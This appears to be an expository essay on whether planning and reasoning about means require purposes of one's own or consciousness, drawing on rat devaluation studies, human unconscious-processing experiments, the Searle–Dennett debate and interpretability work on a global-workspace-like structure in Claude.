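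Ana differs from a machine in an important way, because she adopted her end to serve others of her own. She wants the pay, perhaps for her children, and she can resign. She also learned to plan over many years of pursuing things she wanted. So her case shows that someone who already has ends can serve a borrowed one skilfully, but it doesn't show that something could become skilful without ever having had ends of its own.

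A machine can be good at pursuing an end that someone else gave it. AlphaZero's designers gave it the end of winning, and it learned to play chess better than any person without having pursued anything else before. We can also imagine two agents that differ only in where their goal came from. One engineer rewards her agent for reaching a particular square in a corridor. Another engineer means to reward his agent for reaching a different square, but he mistypes the number and rewards it for reaching the same square as hers. If their training is identical, the two agents will make the same moves in every situation, so no test of skill could show which agent has the goal its engineer intended.

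In practice, the origin of an end can affect what a system learns. An animal that has to feed itself meets a wider range of problems than a program built to win one game, but designers can train a machine on many kinds of problems too. Shea can accept all this, because his contrast concerns kinds of purpose, not competence. He thinks the contrast matters for the ethics of AI, the welfare of AI systems and how society should plan for them.

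### Goals that undo each other

Another of Shea's requirements does affect skill. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, he argues that agents need ways to stop their goals from undermining each other. He gives the example of holding back at a buffet because his friends would think less of him if he gorged himself. He wants both the food and their respect, and has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way. If he held back at one moment and gorged himself the next, he would lose the respect he had held back to keep.

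Anyone who attributes goals from behaviour alone already requires some coherence, because no set of goals predicts behaviour well when that behaviour keeps undoing itself. Realists look instead for internal representations of goals and calculations about how to reach them, but a system could have both and still work against itself. Suppose a language-model agent has to keep a program both fast and easy to read. On Monday it rewrites the code for speed, on Tuesday it undoes those changes to make the code readable, and on Wednesday it starts again. Each change is a good means to one of its goals, but by the end of the week the agent has made no lasting progress, like the coffee drinker who paid for three swaps and got her first cup back.

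More sophisticated agents face a greater risk of this, because they have more complicated ways of choosing and controlling what they do. Shea therefore treats mechanisms for coherence as a further dimension of agency, and thinks engineers will have to design or train them into AI agents. He doesn't demand perfect coherence, since people often fall well short of it.

Language models in particular may need such mechanisms because their apparent values can change within a conversation. An assistant that turned into Aura halfway through a repair might no longer aim to finish it. Beckmann and Butlin think that a single persona, such as the assistant or Aura, has more coherent beliefs and desires than the whole conversation. If they are right, each persona might be consistent enough in its aims to finish the repair, even though the conversation as a whole is not.

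## What does consciousness add to planning in people and animals?

People are conscious of at least some of the planning they do for their own ends. To find out what consciousness contributes, psychologists have kept information out of people's awareness and recorded what those people could no longer do with it. Animals cannot report what they experience, so researchers first had to show that animals plan at all.

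### A rat, a lever and a spoiled pellet

A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or only because pressing in that box has produced food before. As long as the food stays good, the two explanations predict the same behaviour.

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) separated goal-directed action from habit by making rats dislike a food they had worked for. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the method. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then repeatedly gave one group pellets followed by an injection that made them ill, until those rats ate fewer pellets. Another group had the same pellets and the same illness, but at separate times. Finally, all the rats could press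 the lever again, but it no longer produced anything. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

The test depends on withholding the pellets. If pressing had still produced them, the rats could have learned to press less from repeatedly getting pellets they disliked. Because the pellets were withheld, no rat had ever pressed the lever and got something it disliked. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now bad. The corridor agent with a world model could do this, while the one with a table of stored values would have gone on pressing. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it changes with the value of its outcome in this way, and a habit if it doesn't.

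Adams later found that the amount of training matters. Rats that had earned about 100 pellets before the illness pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. So a well-practised rat can be very good at getting food without acting for the sake of it, and only a change in the food's value reveals this.

Overtraining produces habits less reliably than it once seemed to. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had just drunk alcohol still pressed less for it after at least 100 training sessions.

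In people, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, failed in five attempts to produce habits by overtraining. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. A student with a habit would have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist, but the extra practice did not make this more common. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, add that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they don't devalue the outcome enough, because a person who still somewhat wants a snack, for example, has a reason to keep working for it.

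### Does the rat have to taste the change?

None of this requires the rat to be conscious, but Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson argued that consciousness plays a role when an animal learns what an outcome is worth. They trained thirsty rats to press for sugar solution in a single session and made them ill straight afterwards. The next time, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again after the illness.

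Hunger works in a similar way. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine taught well-fed rats to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before. When he later made some of them hungry, they pressed more than the rats that were still well fed only if they had already eaten that food while hungry.

Dickinson told a similar story about himself. He ate watermelon for the first time, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next day he went looking for more watermelon, and didn't discover that it now disgusted him until he tasted it.

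In Balleine and Dickinson's theory, an animal's planning system stores which actions lead to which foods, but it has no direct access to the processes that register illness or hunger. Conscious pleasure or disgust connects the two. When the animal tastes a food, the feeling gives the planning system the food's current value, which the system can use later without any feeling.

Robert Rescorla found evidence against this in the 1990s. After a food had been paired with illness once, his rats worked less for it even though they hadn't tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that whether rats need to taste the food again depends on how close the action is to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for sugar solution, or to do these in the opposite order. Immediately after the sugar session, half of the rats got an injection that made them ill.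 The other half got the same injection six hours later. When tested without sugar, the rats injected immediately performed the final action less than the others, but performed the earlier action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the earlier action but didn't affect the final one.

This reconciles the findings but narrows the theory. It may also account for a result that *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* presents as an apparent contradiction. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever's appearance signalled a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. When the experimenters made the rats salt-deficient, the rats went straight to the lever, though they had never tasted salt while they needed it. But these rats were approaching a signal and had not learned to do anything to get the salt,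 so their behaviour may be more like the final action in Balleine's chain than the earlier one.

A more basic difficulty is that these experiments varied whether the rats tasted the food, not whether tasting it felt like anything. Suppose a program has a world model and a stored value for each food, and updates that value only when it eats the food. After an illness, it would keep working for the food until it next tasted it, as the rats did. The results are good evidence that rats learn a food's value through contact with it, but the program shows that they can be explained without the further hypothesis that a feeling provides that value.

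In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) are sympathetic to the theory, but they accept that it is logically possible for unconscious systems to signal value, though this would have needed a different evolutionary history. They also cite experiments by Lina Skora and colleagues, in which people failed to learn from rewards when the shapes that signalled them were hidden from awareness. However, these people could still feel the pleasure of a reward even though they were unaware of the shapes.

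A test of the theory in people would have to hide the reward from awareness. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* mentions a study in which pictures of pizza or pie, flashed too briefly to see, changed how people responded for food they had already eaten their fill of. These people were following instructions, and it seems to be unknown whether unseen rewards would have the same effect on a newly learned action.

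### Goals that people don't notice

Some psychologists have claimed that people can pursue a goal without knowing that they have it. In 2001 John Bargh and colleagues reported five experiments in *The Automated Will*. In one, students whose first word-search puzzle contained words such as "win" and "achieve" found more words in later puzzles than students whose first puzzle did not. In another, a voice on an intercom told students to stop working. A hidden camera showed that more than half of those who had seen achievement words carried on, compared with about a fifth of the rest.

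In *The Unconscious Will* (2010), Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts reviewed evidence that people can pursue goals unconsciously. They proposed that this happens when a cue activates a goal that people already associate with something positive. In one of their group's studies, people squeezed a handle harder after words about exertion were flashed too briefly to read, but only if those words were paired with pleasant words that they could read.

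In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues repeated two of Bargh's experiments and found no effect in either. But in their 2023 meta-analysis *Priming Behavior*, Dai and colleagues combined 351 studies and found an average effect of about 0.37 standard deviations, which changed little when they corrected for unpublished failures. Such corrections are uncertain, and an average over many procedures doesn't show that a particular experiment is sound when others have failed to repeat it. There is probably some effect of this kind, but it is smaller and less reliable than the early studies suggested.

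Even the original results would not have shown unconscious planning. The students read the words, knew that they were doing a puzzle, and consciously looked for the answers, though they didn't know why they were trying so hard. At most, the end they were pursuing came from an unconscious source.

In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed that people make complicated decisions better without conscious deliberation. Their participants read descriptions of four cars and then either thought about them for four minutes or solved anagrams. When each car had twelve features, those who had solved anagrams chose better. Dehaene (2009) objected in the lecture *L'inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales* that all the participants had studied the cars consciously beforehand and could have thought about them between anagrams. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues later ran a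 much larger version of the experiment and found no advantage for the distracted group.

### Acting on what one denies seeing

People with blindsight, who can make good guesses about things they deny seeing, provide a more direct test. Some can point accurately at objects in their blind field when asked to, but Dehaene notes that they never act on those objects on their own initiative.

This may be slightly too strong. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man, blind after two strokes, who walked down a corridor around boxes and other obstacles that he did not know were there. But he set out because the experimenters asked him to, so unconscious vision guided his walk without prompting it.

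A patient known as GY had to say whether a stimulus was present in his blind field and then bet a small or a large amount on his answer. He was right in 141 of 200 trials, or 70 per cent, but only 52 per cent of his bets were advantageous. If he had always bet the large amount, 70 per cent would have been. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey, who ran the experiment, concluded that he wasn't aware of what he knew. Critics replied that a cautious person with a faint conscious impression might also bet too little.

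An exclusion task is harder to explain by caution, because the person has to use the information *against* an automatic response. James Debner and Larry Jacoby tried one with normally sighted people in 1994. They showed a word briefly between others, and then its first three letters. Sometimes people had to complete the letters with the word they had just seen, and sometimes with any other word. Dehaene's lecture gives the percentages of trials in which they produced the word:

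| Time the word was shown | Told to use it | Told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 61% | 51% |
| 500 milliseconds | 95% | 15% |

When people had not seen the word, they produced it 34 per cent of the time, so a brief glimpse made them more likely to give the word they were supposed to avoid. On a simple model, someone who consciously sees the word always follows the instruction, and unconscious influence is the same under both instructions. The difference between the columns is then the share of trials with conscious perception, which is 10 per cent for the brief words and 80 per cent for the others.

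Persaud and Cowey gave GY a similar task in 2008. A stimulus appeared in the upper or lower part of his visual field, and he had to name the position where it had *not* appeared. He could do this on his sighted side. On his blind side, he wrongly named the stimulus's actual position more often than chance would predict. So the position influenced his answer, but he couldn't use it as a premise in reasoning as short as "it is at the top, so I should say 'bottom'."

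The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that blindsight is poor conscious vision that patients are reluctant to report. But poor vision would more easily explain weak results in an exclusion task than below-chance results.

### Adding two to an unseen digit

Planning usually takes more than one step, with each step using the result of the one before. Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, tested whether people could do this with a digit they had not consciously seen. The digit was 2, 4, 6 or 8, and other shapes masked it. People then had to guess the answer to one of four tasks:

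- name the digit,
- add two to it (or, in other trials, subtract two),
- say whether it is larger or smaller than five, or
- add or subtract two, and then compare the result with five.

People did better than chance on each of the three single-step tasks but were at chance on the last task, which had more than one step. The informative trials were those in which a shortcut gave the wrong answer. For example, if the task is to add two and compare the result with five, the digit 4 is smaller than five but the result, 6, is larger.

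Chaining was imperfect even when people saw the digit clearly. The comparison seemed to begin before the addition had finished, and at first it used the original digit instead of the sum. Sackur and Dehaene concluded that chaining is slow, takes effort and depends on conscious control.

Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, found no evidence that people can follow an unseen instruction to add two unseen digits. In 2012 François Ric and Dominique Muller had reported that people could do this, because they responded faster to a visible 5 after "add" and then "2" and "3" had flashed by unseen. Tal and Mudrik repeated the study with three times as many trials and stricter checks on what people had seen. They tested 269 people to get 126 whose data met their criteria. Many of the others had seen too much or had too few usable trials.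 There was still no effect when they included everyone except those who had seen too much, or in another experiment closer to the original.

A failure to find unconscious addition doesn't prove it never happens. Unseen cues can also affect which task people prepare for. But Dehaene's chapter points out that people had first practised hundreds of times with visible versions of the same cues, whereas Ric and Muller's instruction would have had to work without such practice.

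Time is another obstacle, because the effects of unseen stimuli usually disappear within about half a second. In conditioning experiments, an animal or a person learns that one event predicts another. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that this learning can happen without conscious access if the two events overlap. If a second or two separates them, it requires conscious access, presumably because the learner has to keep the earlier event in mind.

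### Access or experience?

The evidence fits the view that flexible planning in people occurs together with conscious access. Without conscious access, people can still carry out single practised operations and may still increase their effort, but they have trouble combining steps, overriding an automatic response, or starting something new. There are too few good experiments to conclude that they can never do these things.

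Whether the *experience* itself contributes to any of this is a separate question, as Block pointed out about blindsight, which removes both experience and access. Masking a digit also removes both, along with much of the brain's response. According to Dehaene's chapter, the brain responds to seen and unseen stimuli in much the same way for about 270 milliseconds. Activity then surges across frontal and parietal areas if the person sees the stimulus, and fades if they don't.

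A weak signal might explain some of the failures without any special role for consciousness. Suppose, for illustration, that a masked digit affects the addition in one trial in five, and that the faint result affects the comparison in one in five of those. People would know the final answer in 4 per cent of trials. If they guessed in the rest, they would score 52 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from the 50 per cent expected by chance. They would score 40 per cent on the addition alone, with four possible answers, which is detectably above the 25 per cent expected by chance.

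To separate the effects of experience from those of access, an experimenter would need a real superblindsighter, someone who has access to visual information without experiencing it. Dehaene and Naccache would not expect to find one, since they equate consciousness with access. Moncoucy and colleagues take seriously Block's suggestion that experience comes first and causes the information to spread. On both views, people should fail to chain operations on a digit they don't consciously see, so the chaining experiment can't be used to tell which is right.

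The result for people also doesn't necessarily apply to systems built in other ways. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, built a small neural network that adds by counting up. One part takes in a digit, another adds one, and a third gives the answer. The parts exchange information through a shared channel that holds ten numbers, and a controller learns which part to connect at each step. To add three to five, the controller lets in the five, runs the add-one part three times, and sends the result to the output. The network's accuracy was 100 per cent when the digits came as simple codes and 90 per cent when they came as handwritten images.

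This network chains as many as nine operations, while people in Sackur and Dehaene's experiment could not chain two without seeing the digit. One could say the network has a very simple kind of access consciousness, if sharing information in this way is enough. Few people would say it feels anything. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen also trained two standard kinds of network without a shared channel. These learned the additions to some extent, but generally did worse with numbers outside their training range. So a shared channel seems a good way to chain operations, but perhaps not the only one.

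Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and machines may both arrive at such a channel when they have to reuse the results of their own reasoning. If so, the human experiments would be a useful guide to how a machine might organise its planning, though a poor one to its limits, because an ordinary computer program can store an intermediate result indefinitely without it fading.

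## Could something with no experience reason about means?

Experiments on people have not separated experience from access, so they leave open whether reasoning about means requires experience. Several philosophers argue that it does, because reasoning involves thoughts with meaning, or an agent who knows what it is doing, and something that feels nothing has neither.

Most replies start from functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief, a goal or an inference because of what it does, whatever it is made of. The corridor agent that plans with a world model has a state that arises when it detects the locked door, combines with the agent's goal to send it towards the key, and disappears if someone opens the door. A functionalist would call this state a simple belief that the door is locked, and would say that the agent reasons about means when it uses the state to work out its next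 step. Someone can accept this account of reasoning and reject a similar account of pain, so accepting it doesn't commit them to thinking that the agent feels anything.

### Symbols without meaning

The best-known argument against machine reasoning comes from the philosopher John Searle. His *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) responded to claims about programs that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program can answer that he didn't eat the hamburger.

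Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a lot of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to match incoming Chinese symbols by shape alone and choose which symbols to pass out in response. His answers eventually become as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

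In another version, some of the symbols come from a robot's camera and others move its limbs. We could put this robot in the corridor. A symbol comes in, Searle looks it up and passes another one out, and the robot steps left to fetch the key. Searle has no idea that there is a key, a door or a robot. Applied to means, his argument is:

1. A program handles symbols by their shape alone.
2. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them meaning.
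3. Reasoning about means requires thoughts that have meaning, about an end and what would bring it about.
4. So running a program is never enough for reasoning about means.

A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Dennett defended this reply in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books as an ordinary distinction between levels. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, neither would the system. That doesn't follow, because a process inside a man can have a property that the man lacks, just as a ten-kilo suitcase can contain a one-kilo book. Searle may be right that the process understands nothing, but his own ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove it.

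In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) rejects the premise that handling symbols can't give them meaning. He agrees that a program on a shelf does nothing. But a program running on a fast enough machine can guide a body through the world, and he thinks its states then have meaning in the only sense in which anything does. Searle thinks that any meaning in a computer comes from its programmers and users, while people's thoughts have intrinsic meaning. Dennett thinks people's thoughts don't have intrinsic meaning either.

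Dennett adds that speed matters. Suppose two machines run the same program, but one makes a decision in a second and the other, a million times slower, takes more than eleven days. Dennett would say that only the fast one has a mind, because only it can act in time. If Searle steered a robot by looking up rules, it might get through an unchanging corridor, but it could not safely cross a road.

Even if Searle's argument succeeds, it is about programs, not experience. Dennett suspected its real topic was consciousness, but Searle replied in The New York Review of Books that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously. Searle also allows that physical processes unlike those in our brains might produce understanding. So his argument doesn't rule out a machine that understands because of how it is built, without feeling anything.

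Searle rules this out with a separate claim, that a machine's motivation could not be real without consciousness, and that claim needs its own defence. He made it in his review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015).

### Meaning that comes from experience

Philosophers call the "aboutness" of mental states intentionality. The term covers beliefs and desires as well as intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes a "consciousness first" theory, on which phenomenal consciousness explains why thoughts are about things. A strong version would supply the defence that Searle needs:

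1. Reasoning about means requires thoughts about an end and about possible means.
2. A thought is about something only if it is an experience or gets its content from experience.
3. So a being that never has any experience has no thoughts about anything, and can't reason about means.

The theory is attractive partly because keeping track of something does not seem enough to settle what a state is about. Suppose the corridor agent has a state that switches on when the agent picks up the key. The state could be about the key, about being able to open the door, or about a number in the agent's input. A person who thinks of a key seems to know that she is thinking of a key, and what it is like to have that thought may settle what it is about.

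The functionalist can answer that a state's behavior in other situations determines much of what it is about. If we replace the key with one that doesn't fit, and the agent finds this out, a state about the key will stay on and a state about being able to open the door will switch off. This doesn't settle finer distinctions, but experience may not settle them either. For example, two people can have the same mental image of a key while one is thinking of that particular key and the other of keys in general.

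Unconscious thoughts are a harder problem for the theory. A woman who is asleep still believes her ship sails on Friday. Defenders can say her belief gets its content from conscious thoughts she has had or would have. This is less convincing for processes that never become conscious, such as those that let people guess better than chance about a digit they didn't see. The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* calls the theory a nonstarter as a general account of intentionality. Defenders could reply that such processes carry information about the digit without being thoughts about it, but they would then have to explain what a real thought adds to finding the answer.

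### Knowing what one is doing

Another argument starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's work on intention. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, illustrate it with a man who is sketching a robot. If someone asks why he is moving his pencil, he can say "to draw a robot" without having to watch his hand to find out. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. It leads to an argument about machines:

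1. An agent acts intentionally only if it knows what it is doing and why, without needing to observe itself.
2. Reasoning about means, in the full sense, belongs to agents that can act intentionally.
3. Something without experience does not know what it is doing or why.
4. So something without experience can't reason about means in the full sense.

Anscombe's condition is the first premise, and it doesn't mention experience. The argument depends on the third premise, which is doubtful. An agent that plans its way through the corridor has "step left to reach the key" in its plan before it moves, and the plan produces the step. If we gave it a way to answer questions, it could say what the step was for without observing itself. An agent that only follows a list of rules would have to observe where its steps led and guess what they were for. Anscombe's condition therefore distinguishes between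 two machines that need not feel anything.

Zhang and Varshney would not accept this. They hold that people learn to give reasons among other conscious beings who can understand and challenge them, so a machine's explanations only simulate giving reasons. That may be true of explaining oneself to someone else, but a person locked out of her house can work out how to get in with nobody there to ask her why. Their main example is a man who lets an AI tool shade a robot's arm in a picture and then can't say why the shading looks as it does. He has less practical knowledge than if he had shaded it himself, but we can't infer from this what the tool knows.

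In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) raises a related doubt about whether a computer controls what it does or is only a place where causes operate. The doubt remains even if the computer has a built-in desire that it suppresses 80 per cent of the time, so that its designer doesn't directly determine its behaviour. But the same doubt applies to people if events in their brains cause their actions. Some philosophers reply that an agent controls its actions if they have the right kind of causes, and others think that control takes something more, but neither answer depends on whether the agent has experiences.

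O'Brien also describes a cat that stops stalking a pigeon when a dog approaches. O'Brien supposes that the cat feels fear but can't think of the dog as a *reason* to retreat. If such cats exist, having experiences is not enough to recognise reasons, though it might still be necessary.

### What Seth ties to life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness is a property only of living systems, though not necessarily of all of them. His conclusion about computers follows in a few steps:

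1. Only living things are conscious.
2. Conventional computers are not alive.
3. So conventional computers are not conscious.

In support of the first premise, Seth notes that living cells constantly rebuild themselves, whereas a car factory makes cars, not itself. Neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals, so their signalling is hard to separate from what they do to stay alive. He also thinks that conscious perception is rooted in the predictions an organism uses to regulate its body. A computer could simulate these processes without carrying them out, just as it can simulate a rainstorm without anything getting wet. Seth doesn't insist that life must be based on carbon, and he accepts that his whole view may be wrong. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

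None of these premises is about reasoning. To conclude that computers can't reason about means, one would also have to assume that reasoning requires consciousness, which Seth does not do. He adopts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and counts reasoning and goal-directed planning as aspects of it. Since intelligence is about what a system does, he thinks that an accurate enough simulation of it may be the real thing. In this respect, intelligence is like chess, which computers do play a version of, and unlike rain, which isn't wet when simulated.

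Seth allows that some forms of intelligence might require consciousness, and that others might depend on biological processes that computers can't imitate well enough. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, discusses a version of biological naturalism according to which familiar kinds of computer can't do something crucial that animals can do, but he doesn't find it compelling.

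### A zombie goes to Alaska

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically just like a person but has no experience. Suppose the woman with a job offer in Alaska, who chose the free merchant ship over an expensive flight, has a zombie twin, and that physical causes are enough to explain every movement either of them makes. The twin's brain then goes through the same states as hers, and the twin boards the ship. If someone asks why, it answers that the passage is free.

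A functionalist about reasoning would say that the twin reasoned just as the woman did. Someone who thinks that only experience gives thoughts their content has to say that the twin had no thoughts about ships or fares and so did not reason at all. This view is consistent, but the twin chose equally well without experience, so experience is not what makes the woman's choice of means a good one. Anyone who uses Anscombe's condition to exclude the twin has to say that its immediate, correct answer expresses no knowledge.

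Searle holds that brains cause consciousness, so he would expect the twin, whose brain is identical, to be conscious. Seth's view also gives no reason to think the twin would be a zombie, since the twin is alive. But Searle does think that a robot could get around successfully and still "be a total zombie". Dennett objects that an observer could then never tell from behaviour who has a mind. A right-handed person, for example, could not rule out that left-handed people's brains only imitate minds.

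Seth distrusts the method, because imagining something that the laws of nature may rule out tells us little about the actual world. He is right that we can't learn from an imaginary twin whether experience helps real people to plan, because the processes that connect one thought to the next in a human brain may be the same ones that produce experience. The case is still useful for finding out whether someone thinks reasoning consists of those processes or of something further.

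### Why some reject the question

Illusionists hold that experience, understood as a private inner quality beyond anything the brain does, only seems to exist. Others, including Dehaene and Naccache, accept that consciousness exists but identify it with a function. Both groups think that a being with all our functions would have all the consciousness we have. They therefore think the twin could not differ from us only in lacking experience, just as a shop could not sell things to customers all day without trading.

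Dennett thought we should stop believing that pain has an intrinsic feel, separate from its causes and effects. Searle disagreed, and asked his readers to pinch their own forearms. In his view, if it consciously seems to me that I am conscious, then I am, because having it seem that way is itself a conscious experience. He complained that Dennett's view makes us all "complex zombies".

If the illusionists are right, people reason without the private inner quality, so reasoning can't require it. Illusionists can still ask whether reasoning requires the *functions* they associate with consciousness, such as sharing information across the brain. The answer probably depends on the kind of reasoning. An agent can plan how to reach the key without any such sharing, but people seem to need conscious access to chain even two operations.

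### Words and abilities

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Searle denies that it literally played chess, because it was not conscious of anything. MIRI replies by imagining a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight steered by Deep Blue may crush him. He would care how good the machine was at winning, not whether it met someone's definition of a chess player. Stuart Russell similarly says his main concern about advanced AI is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

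Searle does not dispute that Deep Blue made winning moves, and his Chinese room argument assumes that the answers are perfect. If he reserves the word "reasoning" for conscious beings, we can say instead that the machine selects effective means, without changing our predictions of its next move. Whether it has experience may still matter for other reasons. MIRI notes, for example, that we would have to take a conscious machine's well-being into account.

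The disagreement is about more than words when someone claims that a machine without experience could not do a particular thing, such as plan as well as people do or understand other minds. MIRI doesn't rule out such a limit, and Seth leaves room for one. In 1987 Dennett raised a separate doubt, that electronic computers might never be fast enough to control a body as cleverly as a human brain does. An electronic robot that did so would prove that doubt mistaken, but it would refute the claim about experience only if we also knew that the robot felt nothing.

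## How does a language model's reasoning compare with conscious deliberation?

Researchers can test whether a language model handles information in the ways that people do when they deliberate consciously, although nobody knows how to test whether it feels anything. People seem to need to be conscious of the result of one step before they can use it in the next. Global workspace theory tries to explain why, and in July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported that the theory had led them to find something similar to a global workspace in the company's model Claude.

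### A shared channel in the brain

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, speech and balance, which work in parallel and mostly independently. They share a channel, the workspace, which holds very little at a time. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all the processors at once, which is what the theory means by conscious access.

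Suppose a man planning a dinner remembers that one guest is allergic to nuts. Once he is conscious of this, he can drop a cake from the menu, check the label on a sauce and warn whoever is helping him cook, even if he has never used the fact in these ways before. Meanwhile, other processors in his brain keep him upright, and he would struggle to describe how.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop a version of the theory based on neurons, describe two signs that a stimulus has entered the workspace. One is "ignition", a sudden surge of activity that occurs when a stimulus is seen but not when it goes unseen. A stimulus at the threshold produces a strong response on some trials and a weak one on others, but seldom anything in between. The other is limited capacity, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

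### Finding the words a model might say

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which updates the numbers. The model uses the last layer's list to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The lists passed between layers hold what the model has worked out so far, but people can't read them directly.

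People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore looked for internal patterns that dispose a model to say a particular word, either now or later. They call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, because it uses a Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

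J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

- h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for the token at position t.
- h_final,t′ is the list after the last layer, for the same token or a later one.
- The fraction is the Jacobian, which gives the effect of a tiny change in the first list on the second.
- The average covers all these pairs of positions in a thousand sample texts.

They can then read any list at that layer with

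lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the table the model uses to turn its final list into a score for each token, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

Averaging across many contexts almost removes connections that are specific to one text. Suppose a text contains the instruction "if the answer is yes, say *banana*". In that text, the model's internal pattern for "yes" makes it more likely to produce "banana", but the pattern has no such effect in other texts. The average therefore reflects the word that a pattern tends to make the model produce across many contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the lens, describes the lens's output as an expectation over the words the model may go on to produce, and calls the lens approximate.

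Every token in the vocabulary gets its own pattern, or J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than numbers in the model's internal state, so combining enough of them could produce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that combine only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each in a positive amount. The same numbers also carry everything else, so the J-space is not a separate part of the network.

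The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but many overlap in meaning. After Claude had read "shark" in a list, for example, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the list contained unrelated words, only about six of those read so far were present in the J-space at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared after Claude had read only the first few. The model was probably representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate words.

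### Swapping a spider for an ant

A word in the lens might only reflect reasoning that happens elsewhere, so Gurnee and colleagues changed the contents of the J-space and watched what the model did. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most of these experiments. They measured how much of each of two patterns a state contained and swapped the amounts, so a state with three units of "spider" and none of "ant" would end up with none of "spider" and three of "ant". They left the rest of the state unchanged.

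Researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word "spider", but it appeared in the lens output for the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Claude seems to have used the concept "spider" before it had worked out the answer, "8". The researchers compared the layers at which different swaps worked, and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This makes it less likely that the "spider" pattern already contains some "8" and that swapping it changes the answer directly. In 50 two-step questions like this one, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and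 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The J-space also affects the model's answers more than its size suggests. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers identified the pattern for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part was only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the outside part did so in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also prevented it from affecting the J-space.

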